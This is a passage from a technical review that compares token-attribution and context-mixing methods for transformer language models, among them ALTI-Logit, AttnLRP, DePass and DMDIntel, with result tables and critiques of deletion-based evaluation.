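| Indirect object | 14.9 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.643 | 0.829 | 0.131 | 0.239 |
| Verb in natural sentences, most distant set | 16.4 | 0.625 | 0.418 | 0.411 | 0.489 | 0.256 | 0.226 |

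Ferrando and colleagues conclude that Logit and ALTI-Logit consistently match the linguistic evidence better than gradients or deletion. This is true on average, but the gradient norm scores higher on two of these tasks. ALTI-Logit helps most when the subject is far from the verb. When the cue is only one or two tokens away, tracing the mixing lowers the score. With an adjective in between, the score drops from 0.932 to 0.615 in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and from 0.951 to 0.807 in the 12-layer GPT-2 Small. One possible reason is rollout's drift toward early tokens, which grows with the number of layers.

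Deletion does worse than random scores on the first task, even though "these" is the only cue to the plural in a sentence such as "Eva has scared these children". A possible reason is that "Eva has scared" can be followed by "children" but not by "child", so the plural may remain much more likely than the singular when "these" is deleted.

Ferrando and colleagues also compared correct and incorrect predictions, a check that was missing for BERT. In GPT-2 XL, the cue added less to the logit difference when the model chose the wrong word. This is encouraging, but it partly follows from the arithmetic, because the total difference is negative when the model is wrong, so its parts must be lower on average.

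Stronger support comes from the indirect-object task. Wang and colleagues had already used interventions to find attention heads in GPT-2 Small that raise or lower the logit of the correct name. ALTI-Logit also found large contributions from that name in the same two layers, 10 and 11. This agreement checks scores inside the model against causal evidence, but that evidence mainly concerns each head's direct effect on the logit, so it does little to show whether ALTI traces the earlier mixing correctly.

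In a separate test, Ferrando and colleagues used logit contributions to match German source words to English words in translation models. On 508 sentence pairs with human alignments, logit contributions had an error rate of 26.0 per cent for a six-layer model, compared with 41.4 for vector norms and 48.6 for attention weights. For M2M, a 12-layer multilingual model, the error rate was 27.3 per cent for logit contributions and 96.4 for attention weights. Human alignments show which words correspond in meaning, but a model's translation could depend on other words.

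### AttnLRP and the change of model

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the logit and works backward, dividing each unit's score among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. Earlier versions for transformers treated the attention weights as constants, as ALTI-Logit does. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, also gives credit for determining where the model attends. When an attention weight multiplies a value, AttnLRP gives half the credit to each. It then passes the weight's half back through the softmax:

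$$R(s_i) = s_i\Big(R(\alpha_i) - \alpha_i \sum_j R(\alpha_j)\Big) ,$$

where $R$ is the credit assigned to a quantity, $\alpha_i$ is an attention weight and $s_i$ is the raw score behind it. Arras and colleagues show that this softmax rule is gradient×input applied to that step, and that one can compute the whole method by modifying the gradient calculation.

AttnLRP can be used to answer a broader question than a contribution vector can, but its rule shares a weakness with gradient×input. Adding the same number to every raw attention score can change the credit it assigns without changing the prediction.

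Arras and colleagues compared the methods on their 29,000 natural sentences. They used each method to explain the difference between the two verb forms, with the verb's subject as the reference. The values are again mean reciprocal ranks.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| LRP, fixed attention | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
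| AttnLRP | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
| Gradient norm | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 |
| Gradient×input | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
| Random | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

On the same task and with the same reference, the clearly best method is ALTI-Logit for GPT-2 but AttnLRP for Llama. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal, since the two architectures have mostly similar components. In their example sentences, ALTI-Logit gave a high score to Llama's opening marker as well as to the subject. Ranking the tokens again without the marker would show how much of the gap it causes.

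Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek worked on both this comparison and AttnLRP, which makes ALTI-Logit's win on GPT-2 more credible. The Llama result is harder to interpret because Arras and colleagues had to extend ALTI-Logit to that architecture. Even so, a method's rank on GPT-2 evidently does not reliably predict its rank on newer models.

LRP has continued to change. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) calls positional attribution the "missing ingredient" in such methods. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP on the computation graph that automatic-differentiation software builds, which could make LRP easier to apply to new architectures but wouldn't by itself make the scores more faithful.

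### How DePass divides a neuron's output

In *DePass*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues keep a separate vector for each input token at every position, as DecompX does. They run the model normally, then pass these vectors through it with the attention weights, normalization divisors and feed-forward activations fixed at their values from the first run.

Fixing a neuron's activation doesn't determine which tokens should get credit for it. For neuron $k$, Hong and colleagues compute how strongly each token's part $x_m$ matches the neuron's input weights $f_k$, and turn these matches into shares with a softmax:

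$$\text{share}_{m,k} = \frac{\exp(f_k \cdot x_m)}{\sum_{m'} \exp(f_k \cdot x_{m'})} .$$

DecompX would divide the output in proportion to the matches themselves. Suppose two tokens have matches of 3 and −1, and a ReLU neuron outputs their sum, 2. That rule gives them 3 and −1. The softmax gives them about 1.96 and 0.04, so the token that lowered the neuron's output gets a little positive credit.

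The softmax also depends on the length of the prompt. If one token has a match of 2 and 99 others have a match of zero, that token provides the neuron's entire input but receives 7 per cent of the credit. With a match of 5, it would receive 60 per cent. The rule also makes scores depend on how one groups the tokens. In one prompt, the two pieces of "Catalonia" score 6.16 and 1.27 separately, for a total of 7.43, but the whole word scores 6.38 as a single unit.

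Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the softmax rule has a "heuristic origin" and defend it with deletion results. They removed the highest-scored tokens from factual prompts such as "Audible.com is owned by" and measured the relative change in the probability of the correct answer. With Llama-2-7B, removing the top 10 per cent of tokens changed that probability by 80.8 per cent under the softmax rule and by 59.4 per cent under a linear rule that seems close to DecompX's. The softmax rule also did better when they kept only the top tokens. The rule that divides credit more strangely therefore gets better deletion results, which is another sign that deletion doesn't test whether the credit inside the network is right.

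The main comparison tests DePass on six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, using factual prompts and the indirect-object task. In Llama-2-13B, removing the tokens DePass ranked highest changed the probability substantially more than removing those ranked highest by gradient×input, integrated gradients, rollout and other baselines. Keeping only the top tokens produced similar results for all methods, with attention-based scores slightly ahead. The baselines did not include the closest competing methods, ALTI-Logit, AttnLRP and DecompX, so the comparison doesn't show whether DePass improves on them.

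The deletion test has two weaknesses. Its formula takes the absolute value of the change, so a method also gets credit when removing its top tokens makes the correct answer more probable. In a decoder, removing the last token also changes the phrase the model has to continue. If "by" is removed from "Audible.com is owned by", "Amazon" may become less likely for grammatical reasons. Encoder tests that read the CLS row avoid this problem if they keep the CLS token.

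In a second experiment, which tests the tracing more directly, Hong and colleagues added a false statement to each question and trained probes to recognize untruthful hidden vectors. An older method, TACS, removes the tokens whose own vectors look untruthful. DePass traces the untruthful vectors back to the input tokens that produced them, and removes the same number of tokens as TACS. On one dataset, the false statements lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 57.5 to 10.2 per cent. Removing tokens raised it to 25.7 per cent with TACS and 43.1 per cent with DePass.

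DePass did better than TACS in ten of twelve comparisons, including both with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and worse in the other two, both with Qwen models. Because both methods use probes for the same property, the difference is reasonable evidence that tracing the mixing adds useful information. The evidence about the individual scores is indirect, since the experiment measures the final answer.

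### Token masking in 2026

*DMDINTEL* (Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov, 2026) is an example of current work that still relies on deletion. Its method, which is not a context-mixing measure, treats the sequence of hidden vectors as a system that changes over time, fits a linear rule to those changes, and extracts the main patterns. A token scores highly if reading it changes the hidden vector strongly along these patterns.

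The researchers fine-tuned three language models as classifiers and replaced the highest-scored tokens with whitespace. The table shows the resulting drop in accuracy, in per cent. A larger drop is better. PCA is a baseline that uses the directions in which the hidden vectors vary most.

| Model and texts | DMDIntel | PCA | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, negative reviews | 12.57 | 13.68 | 12.18 |
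| Llama-3.2-3B, positive reviews | 19.26 | 18.67 | 15.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, hate speech | 45.50 | 56.88 | 50.66 |
| Qwen3-4B, negative reviews | 10.78 | 12.68 | 15.77 |
| Qwen3-4B, positive reviews | 25.35 | 26.15 | 19.07 |
| Qwen3-4B, hate speech | 44.31 | 47.75 | 57.01 |
| Mistral-7B, negative reviews | 17.76 | 19.76 | 26.75 |
| Mistral-7B, positive reviews | 21.66 | 20.26 | 8.48 |
| Mistral-7B, hate speech | 44.53 | 51.19 | 34.79 |

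By accuracy, DMDIntel comes last in four of the nine cases, although Joshi and colleagues write that it consistently ranks first or second. PCA ranks first in four cases and never comes last. With Mistral, integrated gradients is far ahead on negative reviews and far behind on positive ones, so rankings can reverse between classes even for the same model and task. The table has no random baseline, so it is hard to tell how much of any drop comes from damage to the text.

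The main evidence for DMDIntel is its agreement with GPT-4.1's word rankings, which the researchers checked against human annotators. This agreement is a test of plausibility, in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms. On Mistral's negative reviews, DMDIntel recovers 68 per cent of GPT-4.1's important words and integrated gradients 62 per cent, but the masking test favours integrated gradients by 9 percentage points. The words GPT-4.1 ranks as important are evidently not always the ones this classifier's predictions depend on.

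Joshi and colleagues limited their tests to outputs of one or two tokens. In a longer answer, each generated token becomes part of the input for the next, so a prompt word can influence the tenth token through the previous nine. A single set of scores for the prompt doesn't describe this indirect influence.

### Measures missing from the larger tests

These comparisons on models with more than a billion parameters leave out GlobEnc, DecompX and Value Zeroing, and the original ALTI appears only as a component of ALTI-Logit. Amirzadeh and colleagues tested Value Zeroing on GPT-2, but GPT-2 is much closer to BERT than the larger models are. The GlobEnc and DecompX scores in the prompt-shortening experiment came from BERT, so that experiment doesn't test either measure on a large model.

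GlobEnc can't be applied unchanged to text-generating models such as GPT-2 and Llama. BERT normalizes each vector after adding the residual, whereas GPT-2 and Llama normalize the input to each block, and the residual bypasses that step. The two normalizations that offset each other in BERT therefore don't act in sequence on the residual path in these models, so GlobEnc's strong result from including both is no reason to expect the same benefit.

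DecompX and DePass store a separate vector for every pair of tokens. With 1,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 entries, one layer of a decoder requires about two billion numbers, or 4 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. A text ten times as long takes a hundred times as much memory. Value Zeroing avoids this storage, but it reruns part of each layer once for every token, or 32,000 partial runs for 1,000 tokens in a 32-layer model. The memory and the number of partial runs are both small for the prompts of about 15 tokens in the indirect-object task, where researchers could compare all these measures on the same model.
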